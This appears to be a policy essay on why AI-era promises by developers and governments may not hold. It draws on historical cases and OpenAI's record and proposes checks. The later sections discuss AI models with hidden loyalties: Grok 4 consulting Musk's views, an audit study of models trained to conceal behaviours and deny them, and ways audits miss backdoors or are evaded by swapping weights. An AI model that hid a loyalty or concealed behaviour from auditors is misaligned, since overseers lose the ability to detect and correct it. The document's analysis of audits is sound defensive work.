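AT&T made its promises in 1913, when the government might have broken it up, and the ban on buying competitors weakened once that danger had passed. Economists call this a commitment problem. Nobody can rely on a promise if its maker will later gain by breaking it and others won't be able to punish the maker enough to deter this. Deals over AI are especially exposed to this problem because, within a few years of signing, AI could change how much companies, governments and citizens need one another.

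### Why elites gave people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* why the rich men who controlled Western governments in the 1800s gave the vote to poorer people, who then taxed them. If the rich feared a revolution, they could have kept power and handed out money instead.

Acemoglu and Robinson answer that nobody would have believed the money would keep coming. Once the unrest faded, the elite would have had no reason to keep paying. The vote was harder to take back, and it let poorer people set the taxes themselves.

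In their model, the poor have a chance q each year of being organised well enough to revolt, and the elite pays them only in those years. Suppose the payment is $10 billion and people value each year's money at 90% of the previous year's. A payment every year would be worth $100 billion to the poor. A payment now, followed by payments only in years when they can revolt, is worth $10 billion + $90 billion × q. Suppose also that a revolution would be worth $50 billion to them. If they can revolt one year in five, the payments are worth $28 billion, so money alone won't prevent a revolution. If they can revolt nine years in ten, the payments are worth $91 billion and the poor accept them.

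So a constant threat can make promises credible without any change in who holds power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state while a small elite kept control, whereas Britain and France extended the vote.

British history fits this account well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform bill, told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% by 1927. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites a study by Aidt and Jensen, who found that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 tracked signs of a revolutionary threat. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, party competition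 and pressure from the middle class also played a part, especially in extending the vote to women.

Their model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. But France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup the next year. A transfer of power is a stronger commitment than a promise of money, but it can still fail.

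### When a company would keep paying

Suppose an AI developer has promised the public a payment of T every year. Let δ be the weight it gives to next year's money compared with this year's. Keeping the promise forever then costs it T + δT + δ²T + …, which adds up to T/(1−δ). Let L be the loss that others can impose if it stops paying, for example through lawsuits, new taxes, cancelled contracts, strikes or boycotts. A company that cares only about money keeps paying as long as

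T/(1−δ) ≤ L

If T is $10 billion and δ is 0.9, keeping the promise costs the company $100 billion. The company keeps paying if L, the cost of breaking the promise, is $150 billion. If L later drops to $60 billion, the company stops paying and comes out $40 billion ahead. The size of L when the deal was signed doesn't affect that decision.

| Payment per year | Cost of keeping the promise | Loss from breaking it | Does the company pay? |
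|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion | Yes |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $60 billion | No |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | $150 billion | No |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | Yes |

The last two rows show what could happen if the company had promised a share of its profits and those profits grew tenfold. A fixed penalty that was once large enough would become too small, even though nobody outside the company had lost any power. A penalty that grew with the company would still work, and a bigger company has more for a court or tax authority to take.

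Slow enforcement also weakens a promise. If the $150 billion loss comes only after five years of litigation, the company values it today at about $89 billion (150 × 0.9⁵), which is less than the $100 billion it saves by not paying.

Executives may also keep a promise because they believe in it, or because they need people to trust the next one. The damage to a company's reputation from breaking a promise belongs in L, but executives' personal belief doesn't, and that belief can disappear when the chief executive changes. Giving the public shares avoids part of the problem, because a company can't end the public's ownership just by stopping a payment, though it can dilute that ownership.

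### Why the public's leverage might shrink

Much of citizens' power over companies and governments today depends on their work. They can strike or quit, and governments rely on taxes on their wages. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could remove this leverage. They compare the effect to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and leave more of their people poor. A government that lives on oil income gains little from schools that make its people more productive, and it doesn't need them to consent to taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces labour to have a stronger effect, because oil fields still need some workers and eventually run dry.

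One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies approached oil's share in those two countries, governments would have less reason to invest in people and more reason to please the companies.

But resource income doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and both were ruled throughout by autocrats who had taken power in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant death rate was still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences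 to threats of revolt, which pushed some rulers to share the money. Acemoglu and Robinson found the same mechanism in Europe.

Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still restrain rulers who had advanced AI. A government with good enough surveillance could spot a revolt before it started, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat a revolt already under way. Even a ruler who made concessions could withdraw them after the danger had passed.

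*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines three links between a state and its citizens: taxes, security forces and the law. For example, soldiers and police officers may stop supporting a government that mistreats their families. Each link weakens as AI takes over people's work, and citizens could keep their votes but lose much of their influence over the government.

This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps its army staffed by humans fears falling behind its rivals. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits lobbying against laws that would slow it. Kulveit and colleagues say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

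The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) similarly argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that elites would have no incentive to support a basic income once they no longer needed workers. He calls this outcome a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be very damaging.

So far there is little sign of such a shift in the economy as a whole. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes AI's economic effects as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding, but calls it highly plausible that workers will lose a large amount of income relative to owners in future. The argument is therefore about how L could change, and a promise meant to last for decades has to hold even if it does.

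### Power that does not depend on wages

Governments also look after people who have stopped working. Retired people pay little or no tax on wages and can't go on strike, yet Social Security is the largest programme in the US federal budget, and politicians of both parties are afraid to cut it. Pensioners vote in large numbers, but they also have working relatives and a widely accepted claim to have earned their pensions, so people whose jobs AI had taken might not do quite as well.

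Norway supports the same point. Most of its oil wealth doesn't come from its voters' labour, but they elect the government that controls it, and the national fund now holds more than $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already highly democratic did not. For AI, this is a reason to put strong institutions in place early and to be less pessimistic about countries that already have them.

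Courts don't depend directly on wages either. A judge can order a company to honour a contract whether the person suing is an engineer or unemployed. But somebody has to carry out the order, and a company or president willing to defy a court would comply only if they feared what other officials would do.

A government with a loyal army can seize a data centre by force no matter who pays its taxes, so L could stay very high for a developer that broke its word to the state. This helps the public only if the people commanding the army want the promise kept. An administration could instead let a company stop paying citizens in return for help with surveillance or an election campaign.

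In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a broader objection. He points out that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account only makes matters worse, and that people in it slide towards disaster with little resistance. He expects organised resistance to begin before AI reaches the feared level, because people react to what they think is coming. The November votes against data centres are a small example.

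Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this reply. They think people may notice the danger and still fail to coordinate, because losing economic power makes political power harder to use. Jedlička shows that their account leaves out something important, but doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Protests could win a vote or a law while L was still high, as they did in nineteenth-century Britain, but later protests might win only another promise.

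### When the state changes the terms

Companies have the opposite worry. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described what he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company invests in a country, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers low taxes. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it, so the government can demand more. That same year, Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalize the country's big copper mines. The government deducted what it called excess profits from the compensation, so the American owners of the largest mines received almost nothing at first.

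A data centre can put a developer in a similar position. Suppose one costs $50 billion and earns $15 billion a year above its running costs for five years. The government promises a 20% tax on those earnings. The company expects to keep $60 billion in total, so it builds. The government then raises the tax to 90%, which leaves the company with only $7.5 billion. It would not have built on those terms, but it still makes more by running the data centre than by closing it.

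AI companies have some protection that copper companies lacked. Their chips go out of date within a few years, so a government that wants a modern data centre has to persuade them to invest again. They can also copy a model's files to another country within hours, where the law allows it. But a government can block the move. In June, the United States imposed controls on foreign access to Anthropic's models with a single letter.

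The state may also change terms other than tax. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits, then asked the company to drop them a few months later. Anthropic refused and gave up the advantage its security clearance had brought, but it had plenty of other customers. Vernon's theory would predict that a company refuses while its investment in one buyer is still small.

Power could shift towards either the state or the company. Large fixed investments help the state, while the company gains power if an army or tax office can't work without its AI.

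### Both kinds of reversal in Russia

When Russia privatized its largest companies, the government and a handful of bankers each took advantage of the other's weakness within ten years. In 1995 Boris Yeltsin's government was short of money and faced an election that the Communists seemed likely to win. It borrowed from the bankers and gave them shares in state companies as security. If the government didn't repay by September 1996, the bankers could sell the shares.

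The bankers largely ran the auctions. Menatep, Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, organised the sale of the oil company Yukos, and a rival group of bidders was shut out. Companies linked to Menatep got 78% of Yukos for about $310 million. The leading tycoons then helped pay for Yeltsin's campaign and gave him favourable coverage. The lenders had taken a real risk, since a Communist president might have cancelled the deals. But Yeltsin won, the government never repaid the loans, and the lenders sold most of the shares to companies they controlled. The state thus lost shares that it had formally only pledged as collateral.

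The government found it hard to change the pattern afterwards. In 1997 it tried to sell part of the telephone company Svyazinvest to the highest bidder. Two tycoons who lost the auction used their television channels and newspapers to attack the ministers responsible. Officials had let a few businessmen become powerful because the government needed their help, and then had little to threaten them with.

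By 2003 the state was much stronger. Oil prices had recovered, and Vladimir Putin controlled the security services. Investors valued Yukos at more than $30 billion. According to many accounts, Putin had told the tycoons in 2000 that they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Khodorkovsky funded opposition parties and criticised official corruption. Police arrested him in October 2003, and the authorities presented Yukos with more than $20 billion in tax claims. In December 2004 they auctioned its main oil-producing subsidiary to an unknown company, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within days.

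The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that Russia had enforced the tax claims disproportionately, though it did not find that the case was politically motivated. In 2014, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority owners about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay. Even a large penalty adds little to L if nobody can collect it.

American courts are far more independent than Russian ones, as the California ruling for Anthropic showed, so a company in the United States has better protection than Yukos did. The Russian case is still a warning to the public, because control of the oil passed from a weak state to a few bankers and then to a state company run by the president's allies, and ordinary Russians had no real say in either transfer.

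### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's record is a direct test of whether a developer's promises hold when its circumstances change. In March 2019, OpenAI created a company whose investors and employees could receive only a limited return (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and everything above the caps would belong to OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, and said it might update the arrangement "as the world changes".

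OpenAI may have begun to loosen its profit cap before removing it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times an investment would grow to more than 600 times in ten years.

In May 2025, Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI would replace the capped returns with ordinary shares. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, he wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, to serve everyone who wanted its products. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that demand was much greater than the company had expected.

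Altman's argument about competition has some merit, because rivals make it less likely that one company will earn enough profit to reach a cap. But that also means investors would have lost little by keeping the cap. The cap mattered to them only if they thought profits could exceed it, and its purpose was to ensure that those excess profits would be shared.

OpenAI certainly needed the money. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured. Investors could therefore impose an immediate loss on OpenAI if it kept its old promise, while most of humanity, whom the promise was meant to benefit, could do nothing to enforce it.

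State attorneys general could do more, because they oversee charities. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the nonprofit's veto over new models also came out of these talks. This outcome fits the model, because the promise of nonprofit control survived where officials had legal power to defend it, while the cap did not survive.

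Under the final arrangement of October 2025, the nonprofit received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) stresses that the nonprofit now has a route to large resources before AGI arrives, and announces a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks.

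Whether the public lost by the change depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total (the real figure isn't public). If the company pays out $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit gets nothing under the caps and $130 billion from a 26% stake. If it pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $4 trillion under the caps and $1.3 trillion from the stake, plus whatever the warrant adds. Without the warrant, the nonprofit gets the same amount either way if the payout is about $1.35 trillion. So the public does better under the new arrangement in more ordinary futures, but has less protection against an extreme concentration of wealth.

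### OpenAI's principles and its record on regulation

In April, Altman (2026) promised in *Our principles* that OpenAI would resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". Another principle, adaptability, lets the company change its positions as it learns more. Altman gives the example of temporarily reducing people's freedom to use AI in order to make society more resilient. He also promises to be open about when and why the principles change.

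A fixed rule about AI could easily turn out to be wrong, so some flexibility is sensible. OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2 in 2019, a worry Altman now calls misplaced. Openness about changes also gives outsiders time to object. But the principles name nobody who can stop a change, so in the model they add only public embarrassment to L.

OpenAI did put a number on an earlier pledge, promising in 2023 to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. According to *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026), the team received only 1% to 2%, on ageing hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. Outsiders had no way to check the figure at the time or to make OpenAI provide the rest, although the team's co-leader Jan Leike resigned publicly.

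Salvaggio also contrasts OpenAI's recent proposals with its opposition to SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models. The bill would have required safety plans, outside audits and incident reports, and protected whistleblowers. It would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the cluster would have given researchers and startups cheap access to computing power. OpenAI's April 2026 industrial policy paper proposes audits, incident reports and wider access to AI. Altman had called for similar risk management in testimony to Congress before the bill appeared.

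In its letter of August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) said it supported federal regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow progress and that California's AI safety bill could drive companies out of the state (OODA Loop, *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*). Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

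Salvaggio acknowledges a more sympathetic reading, that a company can support audits and still think a state legislature is the wrong body to require them. OpenAI has also consistently preferred a federal law. But in June 2026 it backed state laws too, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, on the grounds that similar state laws could lead to a national framework (OpenAI, 2026). Congress had still not passed one, so Kwon's objection to a patchwork of state laws no longer seemed decisive.

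Differences between the bills may explain part of the change. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and carries much smaller penalties. California and New York had also enacted their laws by the time OpenAI published its agenda, so it had little to gain by opposing them.

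The same agenda repeats OpenAI's call for a federal law that combines compulsory testing with preemption of state laws. If such a bill comes to a vote, OpenAI's lobbying over the details will be better evidence of whether its promises will hold than its stated principles. The company could press as hard for compulsory testing as for preemption, or it could accept a bill that overrode the state laws and left testing voluntary.

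## Which checks could keep such a deal accountable?

A developer or an administration that would gain by breaking a promise will probably keep it only if someone else can penalize it heavily for breaking it. The people who draft a deal can decide who that will be, what information they will have and what powers they will hold. Other fields already use most of the checks that drafters might want, and their records show how people have evaded them.

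### Who has to agree

An administration that makes a deal on its own can reinterpret it, drop it or keep it secret. A statute binds later administrations until Congress repeals it, and courts can enforce it. Congress can review a deal without negotiating it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the president negotiates agreements to share civil nuclear technology with other countries, then submits each one to Congress, which has 90 days in session to object. A similar rule for AI would let officials bargain quickly but give legislators time to read the deal.

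The nuclear rule is weaker than it looks because Congress can stop an agreement only by passing a resolution that the president may veto. Opponents therefore usually need two-thirds of both chambers. A rule that deals lapse unless Congress approves them would be a better check, but an administration could still avoid it by calling its deal something else, such as a "morally binding" accord.

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive to send Congress the text of international agreements, with secret ones going to committees in confidence. After administrations made more use of non-binding arrangements, which the act didn't cover, Congress extended it in 2022 to the most significant of those. An equivalent rule for AI deals would have covered the White House's unpublished vetting framework. Some of the government's AI testing work can clearly be public. According to NIST's *Towards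 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the government's testing centre, CAISI (now abbreviated CAISSI), asked for public comments in November on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with AI than without it.

A statute can still favour the companies if its parts take effect in the wrong order. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology makes this point in a provision-by-provision markup of OpenAI's plan for federal legislation. Congress can override state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for dangers such as loss of control, and few auditors are qualified to check a frontier developer. If preemption came first, California's law would stop applying before anything replaced it. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal tests were running.

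Citizens' assemblies give the public a more direct say. From 2016 to 2018, Ireland brought together 99 randomly chosen citizens, who heard experts and campaigners and recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. Voters agreed in a referendum by about two to one. France also held an assembly, on climate policy, in 2019 and 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them. An assembly could sensibly decide who should receive the income from a stake in AI companies, or which military uses to rule out. It would have little influence if it met after the deal was signed, or if officials could ignore its recommendations without explaining why.

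### Who holds the shares

A government that owns part of a company may regulate it less strictly, so a public stake needs an owner that doesn't regulate the company. Norway's oil fund is a useful model. The finance ministry sets its rules, and a branch of the central bank chooses the investments. The fund can't own more than 10% of any company's voting shares, and the government aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year.

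The fund also invests only outside Norway, so Norwegian regulators never have to police a company it owns shares in. An American fund that held shares in American AI developers couldn't follow that rule. It could gradually replace those shares with shares in thousands of companies, which would weaken the conflict of interest. But that would also weaken the insurance, because the fund would gain less if AI developers became enormously rich while most other businesses struggled.

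Another Norwegian rule would be easier to copy. In 2022, the state moved its 67% stake in the oil company Equinor from the petroleum ministry to the trade ministry. A U.S. law could likewise bar the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, from managing AI shares. The president would still control both Commerce and the department that managed the shares, and the Supreme Court has recently made it easier for presidents to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A trust outside the government would therefore be safer than another federal commission.

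In 1976, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution so that the capital of the state's oil fund can be used only for investments that earn income. The constitution doesn't protect the yearly payment to residents, so the governor could cut it in 2016. An AI trust should protect both the capital and the payments. If each citizen owned a unit of the trust, a government that wanted the money back might also have to compensate them for taking private property.

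Non-voting shares would stop officials from using the trust to run the company, and a 5% stake would carry little voting power anyway. Norway's fund does vote, and it publishes how it will vote five days before each shareholder meeting. Without a vote, the public would have to rely on laws and regulators to restrain the company.

To protect the stake from dilution, the company could give the trust one free share for every 19 that it issues to anyone else. The trust would then get 1 of every 20 new shares, which keeps its stake at 5%. American universities often ask for similar protection when they license an invention to a new company. That protection usually lasts until the company has raised a set amount of money.

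A company could get round this by moving its most valuable work elsewhere. Suppose it puts its best model into a new subsidiary and sells 60% of that subsidiary to other investors. The trust still owns 5% of the parent, but now gets only 2% of the model's profits (5% of 40%). The investors' money goes to the parent, which may spend it on something less profitable. The clause would therefore have to give the trust the same percentage of any subsidiary or successor.

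### How the terms end

A deal with no end date can outlast the reasons for it. If the deal has an expiry date, both sides have to justify the terms again to renew it, and opponents only have to block the renewal instead of passing a repeal.

The Patriot Act shows that an expiry date gives legislators an opportunity for reform, but that they may not use it until the public knows what is being renewed. The government used section 215 of the act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The section had an expiry date, and Congress renewed it several times with little change. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection when the section next came up for renewal, in 2015.

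Useful terms can expire too. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft that would limit preemption to three years. The draft would also extend to 2035 a cybersecurity law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats. That law lapsed for six weeks during a government shutdown in 2025. A deal should therefore state which terms expire. Permission to use a model for surveillance should end by default, but the public should keep its shares.

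An expiry date alone may come too late, because AI could change greatly during the deal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers expect AI systems to be building their successors without human direction or review in 2027 or 2028. A five-year deal signed now would run until the end of 2031. The parties could agree to reopen it sooner if AI reached a stated level. They could measure this by the share of a developer's research in which AI does most of a task from a general request while people supervise. At Anthropic, that share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

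OpenAI and Microsoft have used this kind of trigger. Under their early agreements, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's later technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI. That gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. In October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any declaration. A deal with a government needs a neutral judge for the same reason. Pistillo and colleagues point out that each developer now chooses its own measures and publishes them when it likes.

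The contract should also specify what happens if the new talks fail. By then the developer may be much stronger than when it signed, and if the old terms continued, it could refuse every change. Suspending its access to classified contracts until the two sides agreed would give it more reason to compromise.

### Who can inspect and refuse

OpenAI's plan for compulsory testing would not let CAISI block a release. Khan concludes that the test would work like a well-funded government team of hackers with a duty of disclosure. Khan thinks publicity and the threat of lawsuits could be enough for most risks but not for catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack.

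The plan's deadline rule makes the check weakest when it is most needed. Suppose CAISI can finish 12 evaluations a year on time and developers submit 18. Six models then go on sale without a completed test, and a developer with something to hide could submit its model when the queue was longest. American drug law, by contrast, keeps a drug off the market even if the Food and Drug Administration misses its target date for the review. As a compromise, Khan suggests giving the tester a limited extension when it misses a deadline.

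Accountability also depends on who does the testing. OpenAI proposes that developers hire outside auditors every year, so the companies would pay the people who check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims already rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. Outside auditors make sense when a government has too many companies to inspect. Khan argues that with about five frontier developers, government staff could do the work sooner and more independently. Developers would still influence the results if they helped write the tests, because the tests largely determine what counts as dangerous.

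Several proposals in Congress go further than OpenAI's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government stop a release and would override state laws. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. The Act would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size, and would give the commerce secretary emergency powers.

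Officials could misuse a power to block AI models, as critics say they did with the June directive against Anthropic. One remedy would be to treat emergency blocks like temporary restraining orders. A federal judge can issue such an order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar rule, the government could still block a model within hours, but it would soon have to show a judge its evidence. In June it kept controls on Anthropic's models for 18 days without doing so.

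Courts can't review a deal if nobody has standing to sue over it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, describe a case in which an appeals court found that the Biden White House had unconstitutionally pressed social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was legal. A law on AI deals could let state attorneys general and rival developers sue, though they would still have to show that the deal had harmed them.

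Courts and regulators also need to learn of violations, which often only employees know about. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend secure channels through which staff can report dangers to the government without retaliation. The Securities and Exchange Commission runs a successful programme for reports of financial fraud, and pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. But protection depends on how the law defines its terms. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the law behind that programme did not protect an employee who had complained only to his own managers. Khan sees a similar weakness in OpenAI's proposal, which would protect reports of "severe risks" without defining them.

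Companies can also discourage reports privately. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. People who work on secret contracts can generally report concerns only to an inspector general or a congressional committee. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. A whistleblower clause should therefore offer at least one channel that the president doesn't control.

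Legislators and judges will find it hard to check an executive whose AI is much better than theirs. Congress had a comparable problem with budgets until 1974, when it created the Congressional Budget Office to stop depending on the president's figures. Congress could now demand the same models as the executive, on the same day and with enough computing power to use them. Executive officials should not be able to read Congress's queries, because they could then watch an investigation develop. Congress could also lose this capacity through its own choices. In 1995 it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had created in 1972 to advise it on science.

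### Keeping AI loyal to the law

Equal access would not help much if every branch of government used a model that secretly favoured the president or a chief executive. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends checks on the AI systems themselves. Developers and governments would adopt rules against using AI to seize power, audit models for secret loyalties, share powerful capabilities among several parties and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

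A rule against misuse could require a military model to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must when an order is clearly illegal. Officials could evade it by having a government lawyer declare the order lawful, so the rule should also require the model to follow court rulings. Officials could also ask the developer for a version without the restriction. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* recommends that companies prevent anyone from replacing a deployed model with one that has different weights or instructions. Otherwise, an auditor might approve one model while the army used another.

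One deployed model has already behaved in a way that resembles a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) mentions a frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. In July 2025, users noticed xAI's Grok 4 searching for Elon Musk's opinions. They could see the searches, but a model that hid its reasons would be much harder to catch.

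*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current audits work. The researchers trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly siding with a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. With the best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, the figure rose to 58%.

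Success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool worked in more than 80% of attempts on models that had read documents describing the behaviour, but it helped much less with models that had learned from examples. The investigator was a small model from 2025, so a newer one might do better. But every model tested had a behaviour to find, so the results don't show how often an audit would wrongly flag a model that had none.

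Repeating an audit may help less than expected, because auditors who use similar methods will often miss the same things. If three audits each had a 58% chance of success, at least one would succeed 93% of the time, but only if the audits were independent. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that Anthropic had trained to misbehave.

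Auditors seem to do better when they can see more than the finished model. Dillingham and colleagues cite an experiment in which the teams that found a planted goal all had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that could only question the model failed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) also found that checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. So a deal should guarantee auditors access to the training data, along with records that nobody can alter undetected.

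A deal could also include tests of its auditors. Airports sometimes show security staff fake weapons on their X-ray screens to estimate how many real ones they might miss. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in developers' internal work in the same way. A deal could extend this idea by giving auditors a few models with planted loyalties and a few without, to measure how often they miss a loyalty and how often they report one that isn't there.

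In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge the main defences (audits, secure computers, checks on training data and monitoring of models in use) to be significantly underdeveloped. They want intelligence agencies to test developers' security, and private companies to try to corrupt the models. That should work well against foreign spies. But Dillingham and colleagues point out that every government body now able to examine frontier models belongs to the executive, which has no reason to check whether models are secretly loyal to it. They propose a technical team that answers to Congress. Developers might welcome such a team, because if an official asked them to build in a hidden loyalty, they could reply that somebody would find it.

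Buying from several AI suppliers can limit the damage if one supplier's model has a hidden loyalty that nobody detects. Congress already requires the Pentagon to have at least two kinds of rocket that can launch its satellites. Suppose each supplier's model has a 10% chance of being compromised. If one supplier runs all of an army's drones, the whole force has a 10% chance of being compromised. If three suppliers each run a third, the chance that all are compromised falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is rises to 27%. The split is safer only if the other two-thirds of the force could stop the compromised third. The 0.1% figure also assumes that the suppliers fail independently, which they would not if one official had pressured all three.

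### A 5% deal, redrafted

Suppose a developer offers the government 5% of its shares, and the Commerce Department drafts a short agreement. The redraft adds the checks.

| Clause | First draft | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The commerce secretary and the chief executive sign | The deal takes effect only if Congress approves it, after a citizens' assembly has reported |
| Publication | Confidential | The text is public, and members of both parties see any secret annex |
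| Ownership | Commerce holds voting shares | An independent trust holds non-voting shares and pays every citizen equally |
| Dilution | No protection | The trust gets one free share for every 19 issued to others, and the same percentage of any subsidiary |
| Benefit to the developer | Quicker reviews and support for preemption | No special treatment |
| Testing | Voluntary | A public tester can block release or wide internal use on listed grounds; an emergency block ends after 14 days unless a judge extends it |
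| Loyalty | No terms | The model puts the law and court rulings above any official's orders, and auditors who answer to Congress see its weights and training data |
| Access | The executive only | Congress and the courts get the same models on the same day |
| Military use | One supplier | At least two suppliers for any critical system |
| Enforcement | Private talks | The trust, state attorneys general and rival developers can sue, and staff can report violations to Congress |
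| End | No date | Military permissions expire after three years, or when AI leads half of the developer's research; the trust keeps its shares |

The developer might not sign the redraft, because it would still give away 5% of the company and would take on several new duties, with only public goodwill in return. The checks that protect outsiders remove much of what made the first draft attractive to both parties. Congress could impose most of these duties on every developer whether or not anyone donated shares, which would also stop a company from using a donation to get gentler terms.

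Some of the checks conflict. When a tester publishes a result, the public learns that a model's safeguards failed, but criminals may also learn where to look. Software researchers often handle this by giving a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The tester could announce at once that a model had failed but withhold the method for 90 days, and a judge could decide on any extension. If nobody can fix the flaw, as with a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon, the details would have to stay secret.

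Sharing a powerful model also makes theft more likely. If ten institutions each had a 2% chance a year of losing control of it, the chance that at least one did would be about 18%. Congress and the courts could reduce the risk by using the model on a few well-protected computers instead of holding their own copies. But whoever ran those computers could cut off Congress and the courts in a crisis, so the executive should not run them.

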